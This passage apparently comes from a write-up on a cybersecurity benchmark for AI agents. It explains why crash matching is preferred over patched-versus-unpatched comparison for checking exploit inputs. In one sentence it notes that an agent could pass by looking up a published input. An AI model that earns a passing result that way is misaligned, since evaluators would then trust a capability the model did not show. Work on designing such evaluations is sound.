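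The developers prefer matching the crash to comparing a vulnerable program with its repaired version, the method used in CyberGym and CyberFactory. An incomplete repair can make that comparison reject a correct input, and unrelated changes between the versions can also alter the result. Crash matching avoids both problems and needs no language-model judge. It does not prevent an agent from looking up an input published by someone else, and it does not apply to tasks such as guessing a weak password, where a successful attack causes no crash.
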